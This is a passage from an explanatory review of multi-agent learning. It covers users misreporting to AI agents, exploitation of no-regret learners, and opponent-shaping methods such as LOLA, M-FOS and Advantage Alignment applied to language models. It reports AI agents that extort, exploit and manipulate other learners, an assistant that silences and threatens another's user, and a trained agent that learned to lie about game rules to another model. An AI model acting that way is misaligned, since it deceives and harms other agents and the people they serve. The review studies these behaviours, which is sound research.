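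More observations may not help if the situation never varies. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds imperfectly, but in line with their own reward. It proves that in some games, watching the follower respond to one fixed policy doesn't teach the leader enough to choose a good policy later, even with unlimited data. If the leader can try different policies, its expected shortfall after K interactions shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K.

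This suggests that Omar's assistant should ask him again where Maria's assistant cannot see his answer and so cannot punish him for it. But the method helps whoever controls the interaction, so Maria's assistant could also vary its threats to find out how Omar responds.

### When people misreport for their own benefit

Much of the later work with several humans studies people who distort their own feedback. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) considers one AI that serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each person cares only about their own reward, so each may exaggerate. Suppose the AI copies the average of two people's demonstrations. Maria wants 60% of the output to be paperclips, and Omar demonstrates 20%. If Maria honestly demonstrates 60%, the AI produces 40%, but if she demonstrates 100%, it produces the 60% she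 wants. Gibbard's theorem, a result in voting theory, implies that almost any way of combining people's demonstrations is open to this kind of gaming.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the same concern to people who rate language models, and defines a training method as strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) analyses users who gain by misleading an agent that works only for them. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that when several people share one assistant, current interfaces merge their messages into a single user role, with only a label to show who said what.

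These models leave out an assistant that targets another assistant's user. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives each person their own agent, but it leaves out this case too, because only the agents act and there is no human feedback to distort. The paper distinguishes failures of control, where an agent does not serve its own user, from failures of cooperation between agents. In the vaccine game, conflict between the assistants causes a failure of control, because Omar's assistant stops serving him once Maria's has silenced him.

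Fickinger and colleagues propose that the AI learn from actions that matter to the person who takes them. Someone who exaggerates how much they like paperclips is then left with the paperclips they made. When three people vote on three options, lying is worthwhile under one third of the preferences a voter could have. Giving the voter's own action as much weight as the AI's reduces that share to one ninth, and giving it enough weight makes honesty always the best choice.

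This helps less when someone is under threat. If Omar had to show his preference by making two vaccines himself, he would lose only 1.2 points by pretending to prefer type one, far less than if Maria's assistant destroyed everything.

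## Can a learning agent be exploited by one that knows how it learns?

In the vaccine game, Maria's assistant influenced Omar's by silencing the person Omar's assistant learned from. Other agents learn from their own results, seeing what each action would have earned and shifting toward the ones that have done well. An opponent that knows this can choose its moves to influence what the learner does later. This matters in practice because sellers on Amazon and Airbnb already leave repeated decisions to algorithms, as *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), a review of the field, points out.

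### Regret and swap regret

Suppose Maria's and Omar's scheduling assistants play their game once a week for ten weeks. Omar's assistant scores 2 for a shared afternoon, 1 for a shared morning and 0 if the slots differ. Its record looks like this:

| Omar's assistant names | Maria's names morning | Maria's names afternoon | Omar's score | Score from naming the other slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning (5 weeks) | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 3 | 4 |
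| Afternoon (5 weeks) | 4 weeks | 1 week | 2 | 4 |

Regret is how much more a learner would have earned by always playing the single best action in hindsight. Omar's assistant scored 5. It would have scored 7 by always naming the morning and 6 by always naming the afternoon, so its regret is 2.

Swap regret is the total the learner could have gained by replacing each action, in all the rounds where it played that action, with the best single alternative. Naming the afternoon in the five weeks when the learner named the morning would have gained 1 point, and naming the morning in the five weeks when it named the afternoon would have gained 2, so the swap regret is 3.

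A learner has "no regret" if its average regret per round shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does. "No swap regret" is defined the same way but is harder to achieve. Regret and swap regret are both calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, so they don't account for whether Maria's assistant would have behaved differently if Omar's had.

A standard no-regret method is exponential weights, also called multiplicative weights. The learner gives every action a weight, raises that weight by a fixed percentage for each point the action would have earned, and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. With three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a well-tuned version has an average regret per round of at most about 0.21 over 100 rounds and 0.021 over 10,000.

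Exponential weights is also mean-based, which means that the learner rarely plays an action whose running total is well behind the best one. In a game of 10,000 rounds, for example, a mean-based learner might have at most a 5% chance of playing any given action that is more than 500 points behind. If each point raises an action's weight by 1%, a learner using exponential weights is about 145 times less likely to choose an action 500 points behind than the best one.

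### What an opponent can secure by commitment

The Stackelberg value is the most a player can get by committing to a strategy in advance against an opponent who best responds. The strategy can be random, such as naming the morning 70% of the time. In the scheduling game, Maria's assistant has a Stackelberg value of 2, because if it commits to the morning, Omar's assistant does best by naming the morning too. A player's Stackelberg value is never lower than its payoff in any Nash equilibrium, and here it is twice what Maria's assistant gets in the afternoon equilibrium.

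Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a player who knows the game can get an average payoff as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. Maria's assistant only has to name the morning every week. Each time Omar's assistant answers with the afternoon, it scores 0 where the morning would have scored 1, so its regret against the morning grows by a point. Because a no-regret learner's average regret must approach zero, Omar's assistant ends up naming the morning almost every week. Maria's assistant misses some meetings along the way, but it doesn't need to lie or make threats.

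In other games, the learner may be indifferent between the response the opponent prefers and another one. The opponent then adjusts its strategy slightly to make its preferred response strictly better for the learner, and so gets slightly less than the Stackelberg value.

The harder question is whether an opponent can do better than this by changing its behaviour over time. Deng and colleagues prove that it cannot, beyond an amount that becomes negligible per round, if any one of these conditions holds:

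- The game is constant-sum, meaning that the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number.
- The learner has only two actions.
- The learner has no swap regret.

In a constant-sum game, the opponent can gain only what the learner loses. A no-regret learner earns at least as much as it would from the best single reply to the opponent's overall mix of moves, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing the order of its moves.

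With two actions, having no regret implies having no swap regret. In the scheduling record, Omar's assistant would have gained 2 points by always naming the morning and 1 by always naming the afternoon. Swapping both actions would have gained it the sum, 3. So if neither simple change gains anything, swapping both actions doesn't either.

### A learner with no regret that loses its way

The protection can fail when the learner has three actions. Deng and colleagues prove this with a game in which the opponent chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. Each cell below lists the opponent's payoff first. In their version, the learner's payoff for Top and Left shrinks as the game gets longer, but here it is fixed at 0.1 to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

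| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but it cannot achieve this by committing to a strategy. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the opponent loses 2 per round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0 whatever the learner does. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0, which it can get by always playing Top.

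Now suppose they play 200 rounds. The opponent plays Top for the first 100 and Bottom for the last 100. The learner keeps a running total, for each of its actions, of what it would have earned by playing that action in every round so far. For simplicity, let it always play the action with the highest total, starting with Left and switching to Right when the two tie.

| After round | Left total | Mid total | Right total | Learner plays next | Opponent's winnings |
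|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 50 | 5 | −50 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −100 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 101 | 9 | −99 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | −90 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 111 | −1 | −89 | 0 | Right | 2 |
| 150 | −40 | −50 | 0 | Right | 80 |
| 199 | −89 | −1 | 0 | Right | 178 |
| 200 | −90 | 0 | 0 | – | 180 |

During the first 100 rounds, Left builds up a small lead and Mid falls to 100 points below zero. The opponent then switches to Bottom, which makes Mid the learner's best response. Left loses its lead within ten rounds, and the learner moves to Right, whose total has stayed at 0. Mid gains a point in every round after the switch but catches up with Right only when the game ends. The opponent collects 2 points in each of the last 90 rounds, for an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game. The smaller the learner's payoff for Top and Left, the sooner it moves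 to Right, and the closer the opponent's average gets to 1.

The learner finishes with a total of 0. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0, so it has no regret. Its swap regret is 90, because it could have earned a point in each of the last 90 rounds by playing Mid instead of Right.

A learner that always picks the action with the highest total cannot guarantee no regret, because an opponent that foresees its choice can give that action a reward of 0 and another a reward of 1 every time. Exponential weights avoids this by choosing at random, and it would move from Left to Right gradually instead of all at once. Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan still works in a long game against exponential weights and every other mean-based learner.

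More generally, the opponent can predict a mean-based learner from its running totals and choose moves that push those totals in a useful direction. Deng and colleagues show that finding the most profitable plan means finding the best path through the space of possible totals, but they could not give a general method for computing it. Gradient-based shaping, used with reinforcement learners, is another way to look for such plans.

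### Why low swap regret closes the gap

To see where the opponent's profit came from, sort the 200 rounds by what the learner played:

| Learner's action | Rounds | Opponent's moves | Was the action a best response to that mix? | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 110 | 100 Top, 10 Bottom | Yes, tied with Right | 0 |
| Right | 90 | 90 Bottom | No, Mid was better | 2 |

In the "Left" rounds, the learner best responded to the opponent's mix of moves. The opponent could have committed to the same mix and obtained the same response, so it cannot have averaged more than its Stackelberg value in those rounds. Everything it gained above that value came from the "Right" rounds, where the learner was not best responding.

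The general proof follows the same steps. If a learner has no swap regret, each action it plays is close to a best response to the opponent's mix of actions in the rounds where the learner played that action. The opponent therefore averages at most about its Stackelberg value in each of these groups of rounds, and so over the whole game.

Blum and Mansour showed how to build such a learner, and Hartline's review explains the method. The learner runs a separate no-regret learner for each action. Each of these keeps its own totals, weighting every round by the probability of playing its action in that round. In the three-action game, the totals kept for Right would be close to zero when the learner moved there. Each further round of Bottom would add 1 to Mid, nothing to Right and −1 to Left, so Mid would look better almost at once. The learner would switch to Mid, and the opponent would start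 losing 2 points per round. This method learns more slowly, since the bound on regret rises by a factor of about the square root of the number of actions, or 1.7 for three.

The protection can also take a long time to arrive. When mistakes barely lower the learner's score, even a small amount of regret can let the opponent gain a lot. Hartline gives an example in which the opponent scores 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner scores, say, 0.01 if it answers Up with Right, and 0 otherwise. The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0, because Right is the learner's best response if the opponent ever plays Up. But a learner with a swap regret of only 0.005 per round may still be playing Left against an opponent that plays Up half the time, which gives the opponent 0.5 per round.

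*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves the converse. If a learning method can end up with a swap regret of R, there is some game in which an opponent can earn R/2 more than its Stackelberg value. The game used in the proof pays the opponent half of what the learner would have gained from the swap. In the 200 rounds above, this would pay the opponent 0.5 in each of the 90 "Right" rounds, or 45 in total. Commitment would earn the opponent nothing, because a learner that best responds has nothing to gain from swapping. In ordinary two-player games, low swap regret is therefore both necessary and sufficient to keep an opponent from earning much more than its Stackelberg value.

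### Private information and several learners

In many real interactions, one side has private information. A buyer, for example, usually knows what an item is worth to them and the seller does not. Hartline describes a result by Braverman and colleagues (2018) showing that if the buyer bids with a mean-based learning algorithm, the seller can take the buyer's entire surplus by changing the auction over time.

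Mansour and colleagues prove that running a separate no-swap-regret learner for each private situation, such as one for days when the item is worth a lot and one for days when it is worth little, is not enough to protect a buyer from exploitation. One weakness is that the separate learners never check whether the buyer would do better in one situation by copying what it does in another.

The defence does limit the damage, but only to what the other agent could get if it knew the learner's private information. Suppose an item is worth 1 to the buyer half the time and 0.5 otherwise. A seller who commits to a price without knowing the value averages at most 0.5, either by charging 0.5 and always selling or by charging 1 and selling half the time. A seller who could see the value would average 0.75. Separate learners guarantee only that the seller averages no more than 0.75, though in a game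 this simple the seller may not get near that.

Mansour and colleagues found a stronger condition that does limit the opponent to its ordinary Stackelberg value. Under this condition, each complete plan, such as "bid high if the item is worth 1 and low if it is worth 0.5", counts as a single action. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of private situations. With three actions and ten situations, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, plans, and their algorithm has to keep track of all of them.

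*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) largely solved this problem. It defines a variant called profile swap regret and proves that keeping this regret low is both necessary and sufficient to prevent this kind of exploitation. The result covers two-player games with private information and games with several moves in sequence, such as bargaining. The paper also gives algorithms that guarantee low profile swap regret and run in a reasonable time. However, calculating how much such regret a given record of play contains is computationally hard, which could complicate audits based on regret.

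Adding more learners causes a different problem. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider sellers who use learning algorithms on a marketplace whose owner also wants a share of the profit. Even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may gain by manipulating them together. Each algorithm randomizes independently, but their choices can still become correlated over many rounds. For instance, two sellers might both charge high prices in even rounds and low prices in odd ones without communicating.

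Collina and colleagues design algorithms that protect the sellers jointly, but the algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, which can take impractically long in large games. They prove that such long computation is unavoidable in general, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. The sellers could avoid it by sharing a secret source of randomness and acting as one player, but competitors may not trust each other enough to do this, and regulators often restrict what they can share.

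### Opponents who must first discover how the learner works

The results so far assume that the opponent knows the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) drops this assumption and shows that the opponent then cannot, in general, guarantee itself even the Stackelberg value. The paper constructs two games in which the opponent's payoffs are the same but the learner's differ. For any opponent strategy, there is a no-regret learner that keeps the opponent well below its Stackelberg value in one of the two games. The learner can disguise its payoffs by making some bad moves and still have no regret, as long as those moves become rare.

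This protection disappears if the opponent knows enough about how the learner updates. Suppose each player has two actions, and the learner always shifts toward whichever action would have done better against the opponent's last move. The direction of each shift then shows which action is better for the learner against that move. The opponent can try a mix of its two actions, see which way the learner shifts, and halve the range of mixes where the learner's preference could switch. Ten tests narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. The opponent then commits to a mix slightly to the safe side of the estimated switching point. Zhang and colleagues prove that the exploration takes a negligible share of a long game.

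A second method works on learners with more actions if the opponent knows the learner's exact update formula and step sizes. The opponent plays each of its own actions in turn and infers the learner's payoffs from how the learner's strategy changes, even if those changes are noisy. An agent that runs a published algorithm with default settings would therefore be easier to exploit than one whose method is secret. Both methods are designed to earn the opponent only the Stackelberg value. Exceeding it, as in the three-action game, would presumably take at least as much knowledge.

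These opponents plan ahead while the learner follows a fixed rule. In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) study games in which both players choose their learning algorithms strategically. If one player knows the game exactly, there is always an equilibrium in which it gets its Stackelberg value. There may be no equilibrium in which the other player gets its own Stackelberg value. Either that player never learns enough about the game, or it learns enough but cannot use the knowledge, because the informed player would then have chosen an algorithm that revealed less. When neither player knows the game exactly, the one that starts with better information does not always do better, since the other may be able to learn faster.

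### Is it always bad to be exploitable?

In this literature, a learner is "manipulable" if an opponent can earn more than the opponent's Stackelberg value. This measures the opponent's gain, which can be quite different from the learner's loss. In the three-action game, the learner finished with 0 points but would have finished with 20 if the opponent had always played Top. The learner therefore lost 20 points from the manipulation, while the opponent gained 180. Under Ward's definition, the opponent has a manipulation incentive if the baseline is always playing Top. But if the baseline is an opponent that commits to playing Top and Bottom with equal probability, the learner can expect 0 either way and is no worse off.

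Exploiting a learner can benefit both sides. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) cites work on contracts in which a worker who uses a manipulable learner and an employer who exploits it both end up better off. These deals aren't possible with a learner that can't be manipulated.

They therefore compare algorithms by how well each does against every possible opponent. One algorithm dominates another if the learner does at least as well with it whatever the opponent wants, and clearly better against at least one kind of opponent. In some games, another algorithm dominates exponential weights and a broad family of related methods, so there is little reason to use them in those games. No algorithm dominates one with no swap regret, but infinitely many other algorithms are undominated too, so this comparison can't identify a single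 best one.

A learner that has some idea of what its opponent wants can do better than one that guards against every possible opponent. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, assume the learner knows the possible types of opponent and how likely each one is. They show how to efficiently compute the best no-regret algorithm for that situation. In effect, the algorithm offers each type of opponent a pattern of play that suits them both, and switches to a no-swap-regret method if the opponent departs from it. If the algorithm doesn't have to be no-regret, the calculation becomes much harder when there are many actions and many types of opponent.

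### Misinforming one's own agent

Someone who uses a learning agent can also give it false information to exploit how other agents learn. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, by Kolumbus and Nisan, illustrates this with two firms that make the same product. Each firm tells its agent what a unit costs to make, and the agents then repeatedly decide how much to produce. In the example, scaled up here to give whole numbers, the market price is 120 minus the total quantity, and each firm's true cost is 60 per unit.

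If both firms tell the truth, no-regret agents settle, on average, on the Nash equilibrium, in which each produces 20 units. The price is 80, so each firm makes 20 × (80 − 60) = 400. Suppose the first firm tells its agent that a unit costs only 45:

| Reported costs | First firm's output | Second firm's output | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 60 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 400 | 400 |
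| First reports 45, second 60 | 30 | 15 | 75 | 450 | 225 |
| Both report 48 | 24 | 24 | 72 | 288 | 288 |

The misinformed agent produces more than its true costs would justify. The other agent responds by cutting its output from 20 to 15, and the first firm gains more from this cut than it loses by overproducing. An honestly informed agent would not overproduce by itself, because it minimises regret and so takes the other agent's output as given. Its user, however, can anticipate how the other agent will respond.

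The first firm's profit of 450 equals its Stackelberg value. The false report has the same effect as a public commitment to produce 30 units, since the agent will stick to a high output that its owner could not otherwise credibly promise. A better learning algorithm would not protect the second firm, because having no swap regret only stops an opponent from earning more than its Stackelberg value.

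The second firm can lie too. When each firm chooses its best report given the other's, both report 48, and each makes 288 instead of 400. This is a prisoner's dilemma. For reports near these values, each firm gains by lying whatever the other reports, but both earn less if both lie than if both are honest. Their customers benefit because the price falls from 80 to 72.

In another game that Kolumbus and Nisan describe, misreporting leads both users to a better result than honesty. In a class of games like matching pennies, each user could gain by lying alone, but when both lie, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest. Kolumbus and Nisan also report that learning agents can reverse the usual advice about auctions. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a person bidding directly does best to bid what the item is worth to them, but users whose learning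 agents bid for them can gain by misreporting that value to their agents. In a first-price auction, people bidding directly normally bid less than the item is worth to them, but users do best to tell their learning agents the truth.

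## Do reinforcement learning agents learn to shape each other's learning?

An opponent that knows how a learner works can plan ahead to exploit it. A reinforcement learning agent may be able to find such a plan by trial and error. Researchers use the term "opponent shaping" for choosing actions based on how they affect another agent's learning. They mostly study it in the prisoner's dilemma, where two ordinary learners do badly and a shaper can either help its opponent or exploit it.

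### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Each of two players either cooperates or defects. One common set of payoffs is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. But both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did. A player using tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

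Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can also use this power to claim an unfair share. In one of their examples, the extortioner's average gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always three times the other player's. The extortioner considers only the last round. It starts from 1 if it cooperated or 0 if it defected, then adds 1/26 of its own gain minus three times the other player's gain:

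| Last round | Own gain − 3 × other's gain | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so these adjustments must average zero. That fixes the ratio of the gains at three to one, whatever the other player does.

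If the other player always defects, both get 1 per round. If it always cooperates, it gets 1.91 and the extortioner gets 3.73, which is more than the extortioner would get from mutual cooperation. The other player therefore does best by always cooperating, even though the extortioner then defects in 4 rounds out of 11. Press and Dyson simulated players that improved their strategies in small steps against a harsher extortioner, and all of them ended up cooperating fully. A player who thinks the extortioner might relent can refuse to cooperate and hope for better terms, but this doesn't help if the extortioner's strategy is fixed.

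Extortion also works on people. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer strategies in laboratory experiments, and more than half of the extortionate strategies averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

### Looking one learning step ahead

Press and Dyson derived extortion by algebra, but an agent can also learn how to influence another learner. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this, called LOLA. An ordinary or "naive" learner treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. A LOLA agent estimates how well it will do after the other agent's next learning step, taking into account that its own policy affects that step.

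Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. The symbol ∇₁ means the slope with respect to θ₁, and ∇₂ the slope with respect to θ₂. At each update, the LOLA agent changes θ₁ by

δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where δ sets the size of its own steps and η is the size it assumes for the other agent's. The first term is ordinary learning, which moves toward whatever earns more if the other agent stays the same. The second term is the shaping. Its last factor, ∇₁∇₂V₂, measures how a change in the LOLA agent's policy would redirect the other agent's next step, and ∇₂V₁ measures what that redirection is worth to the LOLA agent.

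Suppose Omar's assistant does a favour for Maria's assistant with probability c. The favour costs Omar's assistant 1 and is worth 3 to Maria's assistant, which pays r for it. On average, Maria's assistant gains (3 − r)c and Omar's assistant gains (r − 1)c. Let r be 1 and c be 0.5. Leaving out δ, the first term is −0.5, because paying more is a pure loss for Maria's assistant if c stays the same. The second term is 2η, because raising r by 1 makes Omar's assistant raise c by an extra η, and each unit of c is worth 2 to Maria's assistant. If η is 1, the terms add up to 1.5, so Maria's assistant raises the payment. If η is 0.1, they add up to −0.3, so it lowers the payment, even though a higher one might benefit it after many more steps.

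Foerster and colleagues used prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 0 for defecting against a cooperator, −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating against a defector. Two naive learners learned to defect and averaged −1.99 each. Two LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.04. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28. The naive learner averaged −1.54, which was worse than the agent shaping it but better than it would have done against another naive learner.

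Two LOLA agents can also do each other great harm, because each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1, but if neither swerves, both lose 100. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) found that LOLA agents learned to go straight to make their opponents swerve. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent scored 0.94. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each, while two naive learners averaged about 0.

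### Planning over the whole course of learning

Lu and colleagues addressed LOLA's short horizon by treating the other agent's learning as part of the environment. In their method, M-FOS, each step is an entire repeated game. After each game, the opponent updates its policy in its usual way and the shaper chooses its own policy for the next game. The shaper is rewarded for its total over many games, 100 in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, so it can accept losses now for gains many updates later. It is a shaper mainly because its reward spans the other agent's learning. It doesn't need to know the opponent's learning rule, and standard reinforcement learning can train it.

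With the same payoffs as in the LOLA experiments, the results were:

| Opponent | M-FOS's average | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Both of the exploited opponents scored below −2, the score any player can guarantee by always defecting. A fixed extortion strategy cannot push a well-adapted opponent below that level, but M-FOS did so by changing its behaviour. It played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and outright defection, and the learner adjusted too slowly to keep up.

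The harm was much larger in the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin it collects and loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of its colour. Two naive learners playing each other scored 4.25 each. Against M-FOS, the naive learner scored −24.62, about 29 points worse, and M-FOS scored 44.26. But the naive learner did pick up more of its own coins, and the pair's combined score rose from 8.5 to 19.6. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes M-FOS as guiding the naive learner toward socially optimal cooperation here, despite the naive learner's lower score.

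Two M-FOS agents cooperated in both games. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes this as the general pattern, in which shapers commonly learn to exploit naive learners but learn to reciprocate when trained with each other. To get cooperation, Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS against naive learners and then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents, because training two shapers together from scratch is unstable and depends heavily on how they are initialized.

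### Advantage Alignment

LOLA's second term requires second derivatives, which are noisy and become impractical to compute for large models. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to avoid them. Their method uses advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the agent's average in that situation. An ordinary learner makes an action more likely if its own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces that number with

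A + βγ × H × B,

where A is the agent's own advantage for the action, B is the other agent's advantage in the same round, and H is the sum of the agent's own past advantages, with recent ones counting more. γ is the usual discount on future rewards, and β reflects how strongly the other agent's choices respond to expected reward.

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for the other player, and βγ is 0.5. If things have gone well for the agent and H is 2, the total is −1 + 3 = 2, so it learns to cooperate more. If they have gone badly and H is −2, the total is −1 − 3 = −4, so it learns to cooperate less. In the prisoner's dilemma, this produces something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues prove that, under a technical assumption, LOLA's update has a similar form. They also prove that the extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, so it does not help two agents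 already stuck in mutual defection to escape.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes how Advantage Alignment handles larger groups by adding up the other agents' advantages. Duque and colleagues tested the method in a seven-player game in which apples grow back only if enough are left nearby. Five copies of each trained agent played alongside two agents that overharvested. The best of ten Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63, on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a specially trained exploiter scores 1. The best alternative scored 0.94.

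### Shaping language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted the M-FOS approach to gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google language model. Two copies of the model played 20-round games, each naming one of two moves every round. One copy, the opponent, updated after every game, while the other, the shaper, updated only after each series of five games. The shaper's prompt included a running count of past outcomes, which let it track how the opponent was changing.

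They used four standard games. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who tries it alone gets nothing. The prisoner's dilemma paid 4, 3, 1 and 0, and in a second version the shaper got 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. The average payoffs per round after training were:

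| Game | Two ordinary learners, each | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with bonus | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the opponent cooperated almost every time while the shaper defected. Shaping also worked against opponents whose initial chance of cooperating ranged from 25% to 75%. Giving an ordinary learner a count of the current game's outcomes did not turn it into a shaper, which suggests that shaping depends on learning across the opponent's updates.

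Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used Advantage Alignment to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a somewhat larger model. In their game Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each requests a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the players receive coins in proportion to what they requested. They do best over time by telling the truth and giving all the coins to whoever values them more.

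Ordinary reinforcement learning made every model tested greedy, including versions of Llama and Gemma. The models often reported their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins anyway. Piche and colleagues also trained "cooperators" by rewarding each agent for the pair's total. The average payoffs per round for the Qwen agents were:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
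|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from full cooperation to protect themselves against greedy agents. But they exploited agents that never retaliated, and two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play.

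Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to earn as much as possible against opponents that no longer learned. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to lie about the rules, for instance by making the model accept that scissors beat rock. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate, because the fixed agent retaliated against greedy play. The Advantage Alignment agent could therefore shape a learner even after its own training had ended.

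### Paying another agent to cooperate

An agent can also shape another's learning by giving it reward. In the master's thesis *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) studied agents that learn how much of their own reward to give away. Chelărescu measured exploitation by comparing the reward an agent earned, including transfers, with what it would have earned by learning independently.

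In one game, two agents start in a room with a lever and a door. An agent earns 1.1 by going to the door, but only if the other agent is at the lever, and that agent loses 1 for being there. A payment of between 1 and 1.1 to the agent at the lever would leave both better off. Independent learners stay where they are and earn 0. When agents could make payments, one learned to pull the lever and kept doing so after the other had stopped paying, so it ended up below 0. Paying reduces the payer's own reward, so it learns to pay less for as long as the other agent's behaviour doesn't change.

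An agent that gives rewards to another can also lose by doing so. In Cleanup, where one agent cleans a river so that the other can harvest apples, the harvester gave the cleaner so much reward that the harvester's own total ended at −60, while the cleaner earned 100. Independent learners earned about 5 each. When the harvester tried to give less, the cleaner stopped cooperating.

Chelărescu also gave agents the option to refuse payments. In the lever game, this prevented exploitation, but the agents no longer cooperated and went back to earning 0. This option would not have helped the harvester, which lost by paying too much.

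### When does shaping count as manipulation?

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to manipulate another player's learning, whether or not this harms that player. Ward's definition also requires the target to end up worse off. If "worse off" means earning less than the target would have earned against another ordinary learner, M-FOS had an incentive to manipulate naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, while LOLA had an incentive to cooperate with them.

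The same algorithm can fall on either side of this line. Garcia Segura and colleagues used one method for both versions of the prisoner's dilemma and kept the opponent's payoffs the same. Raising the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 raised the opponent's average payoff from 0.10 to 2.86. A shaper's incentive to manipulate therefore depends on what its designers reward it for, as well as on its ability to shape.

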